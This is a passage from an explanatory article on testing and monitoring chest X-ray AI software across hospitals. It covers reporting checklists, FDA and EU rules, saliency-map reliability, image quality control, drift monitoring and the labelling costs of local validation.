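Items 26a and 26b of the STARD-AI checklist come closest to addressing the spectrum effect, because a study that reports both lets readers see whether its cases were advanced and its controls healthy. The CLAIM checklist recommends the terms "internal testing" and "external testing" instead of "validation", which computer scientists use to mean adjusting a model's settings and doctors use to mean testing it on new patients.

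The words "if examined" leave a large gap in TRIPOD+AI. A study that pools 13 hospitals can follow the checklist without reporting results for any one of them, as long as nobody calculated those results. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist governs reporting and doesn't appraise quality. Readers can appraise quality with PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. One of its four areas covers where the data came from, how researchers collected them and whether they represent the intended patients.

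Even researchers who followed all five might not report everything in the list above. In an accuracy study, STARD-AI's item on how researchers identified patients should lead them to report the route of entry. But no item in the table covers the share of portable films, although it takes only one line to report.

### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell diagnostic software in the United States. Its rule for software that helps doctors find and diagnose disease on images requires a test set with enough cases to estimate accuracy in each important group of patients, including groups defined by how the images were taken. The rule itself sets no minimum number of hospitals.

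Companies' public summaries of AI devices have often included little information about test sites. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2020. For 93 devices, the summaries reported no test at more than one site. Only 41 gave the number of sites, and 12 of those devices had been tested at one or two. Some devices may have been tested more widely than their summaries show, and the FDA has cleared many hundreds more since, so these counts are a poor guide to today's proportion.

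In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay software, which the company describes as one of the first such tools built from a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Training on many films doesn't establish how well the software will work at a particular hospital. To judge that, a buyer would need a separate result for each test hospital, along with the hospital's name or at least its type.

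The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Article 10 requires the data for such a system to take account of the particular geographical and functional setting where people will use it. A developer who trained a model only on intensive-care films would find it hard to justify selling it to family doctors. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, a group that included most software that reads X-rays under the Act as passed in 2024.

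In 2023, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considered software that checks for lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. It concluded that the National Health Service (NHS) needed more research before using the software routinely, because there was too little good evidence about these patients. Results from hospital patients could not make up for this because of the spectrum effect.

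### Checking a tool before installation

A hospital can test a new tool on its own recent films, sending the output to a file instead of to doctors. The threshold is the most urgent thing to check. When Chapagai and colleagues used thresholds set on NIH films, their convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema dropped from 42% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected about one of the 121 films that showed oedema. Their transformer detected none. The convolutional network still ranked the Stanford films well, with an AUC of 0.83, so a local threshold could have recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

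Companies often offer a second safeguard, the saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the film to show which areas contributed most to the model's output. The hope is that a doctor will distrust a pneumonia alarm if the heat lies on the patient's shoulder. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this would work at a new hospital, using 303,768 decisions for each network. Each decision was one film judged for one finding.

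They first compared the maps with radiologists' markings. The hottest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of 520 findings at Stanford, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's map and 88.8% for the points radiologists chose as most representative.

A heat map that highlights the wrong area could still be useful if it looked worse when the model was wrong. To test this, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the ratio is 1.5. Evenly spread heat gives a ratio of 1. They then calculated how often a correct alarm had a higher ratio than a false one. This is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

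| Convolutional network, alarms only | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map ratio | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Distance of the score from the threshold | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The plain score did better at every hospital. The ratio was meant to catch site effects, but adding it to a detector that already used the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, even allowing for uncertainty. In Hanoi it lowered the AUC by 0.023. The detector was trained on NIH films, where alarms with more heat inside the chest were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, but in Hanoi such alarms were more often right.

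The arithmetic of this kind of network helps to explain the result. Its last step averages a grid of features over the film and adds them up with fixed weights. The heat map shows the same weighted features before the averaging, so that

sum of the map = number of grid cells × (score − constant)

The map spreads the model's score over the image, so it can show where the evidence lies but can't independently check the score. The evidence for a confident false positive usually lies inside the chest, as it does for a correct positive. The transformer's maps are not produced this way, but they were no more useful.

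Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, and a radiologist may notice things the number leaves out. They had no radiologists use the maps to catch errors, so the study doesn't show how heat maps affect a reader's judgement. It does support sorting alarms by score. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi alarms furthest above the threshold cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest heat-map ratio cut it to 50%. Discarding half the alarms would also mean missing some real disease.

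Image quality also needs checking before installation. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a free program that sorts films by view, crops them, removes printed text and picks out doubtful ones for a person to review. Their data came from 39 centres in seven countries, but that total includes the British and Spanish centres whose films they used to build the program. They kept three other collections for testing.

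AutoQC removed all the printed text from 88.5% of films, and another 8.9% had no text to remove. It found only 34% of the poor films, with a specificity of 96.7%. Most of the films it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. With those films excluded, it found every poor one. So the program can spot blur, low contrast and bad framing, but a hospital with a faulty detector might get no warning. Removing text also leaves the rest of the site signature in place.

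### Monitoring after installation

A model that passes testing can still fail later, when the hospital buys a new machine or starts admitting different patients. Checking for this directly requires a steady supply of correct answers to compare with the model's output, which few hospitals have. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to check without those answers at two large NHS trusts, by running two commercial products on past X-rays as if they were in daily use.

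Their system compares each film with earlier ones to pick out unusual films, and it records how often the product reports each finding and how often readers accept the output. It monitors the reporting rate with a running total. Suppose the product should report a finding in 10% of patients of a given age and sex, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a report have doubled, which would raise the rate to 18%. Each positive report adds ln(2 / 1.1) = 0.60 to the total, and each negative one subtracts ln(1.1) = 0.095, but the total never goes below zero. While the true rate is 10%, these changes average −0.026 per film, so the total stays near zero. If the rate rises to 18%, the total grows by an average of 0.031 per film, and an alarm set at 3 would go off after roughly 100 films.

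The alarm doesn't show what caused it to go off. A winter with a lot of flu would trigger it, and so would a new detector that makes lungs look paler. It would miss a loss of accuracy that left the number of reports unchanged. Adjusting for age and sex removes only part of the difference between patients.

Luis and colleagues found few unusual films, most of them with quality problems that staff could fix, and few changes in the products' output. The results come from one trust because the system deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late.

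For the third measure, four readers at each trust judged 18 films in each of ten sessions. Their agreement with the software stayed steady at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers take the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests. But the readers may instead have learned the software's conventions. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because it had no correct answers to check the readers' judgments against. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the system.

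### What local testing costs a small hospital

Luis and colleagues note that monitoring needs steady funding, and that many hospitals lack the computing systems and specialist staff for it. AutoQC took about 17 seconds a film on 100 processors and a graphics card, equipment that a small hospital is unlikely to have spare. Labelling the films also takes radiologists' time, which is the scarcest resource.

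Suppose that 5% of a hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia and that a radiologist needs two minutes to label one. Labelling 400 consecutive films to test a model would take about 13 hours. About 380 of them would show no pneumonia, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 3 percentage points. Only about 20 would show it, so if the model detected 80% of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

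The small test is therefore good at showing when a tool raises too many false alarms. If the maker promised a specificity of 90% and the hospital measured 78%, the tool would raise 1,140 extra false alarms a year. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a radiologist 38 hours, almost three times as long as the test, not counting any needless CT scans.

Measuring how often a model misses disease is harder. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, the hospital would need about 246 pneumonia cases. Finding them would mean labelling some 4,900 consecutive films, which would take the X-ray department half a year to produce and the radiologist 164 hours to read. Searching old reports for pneumonia would be faster, but it would leave out cases the hospital's radiologists had missed and probably favour the obvious ones.

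Neighbouring hospitals could share the work if their patients and machines are similar and each still checks its own false alarms and threshold. A small hospital can also use a published test from a similar hospital. Dataset records and site-by-site results save money here because the small hospital can use them to find out whether a similar one exists. A hospital that X-rays mostly walk-in patients can learn little from a test on intensive-care films, and has the most to gain from the 13 hours.
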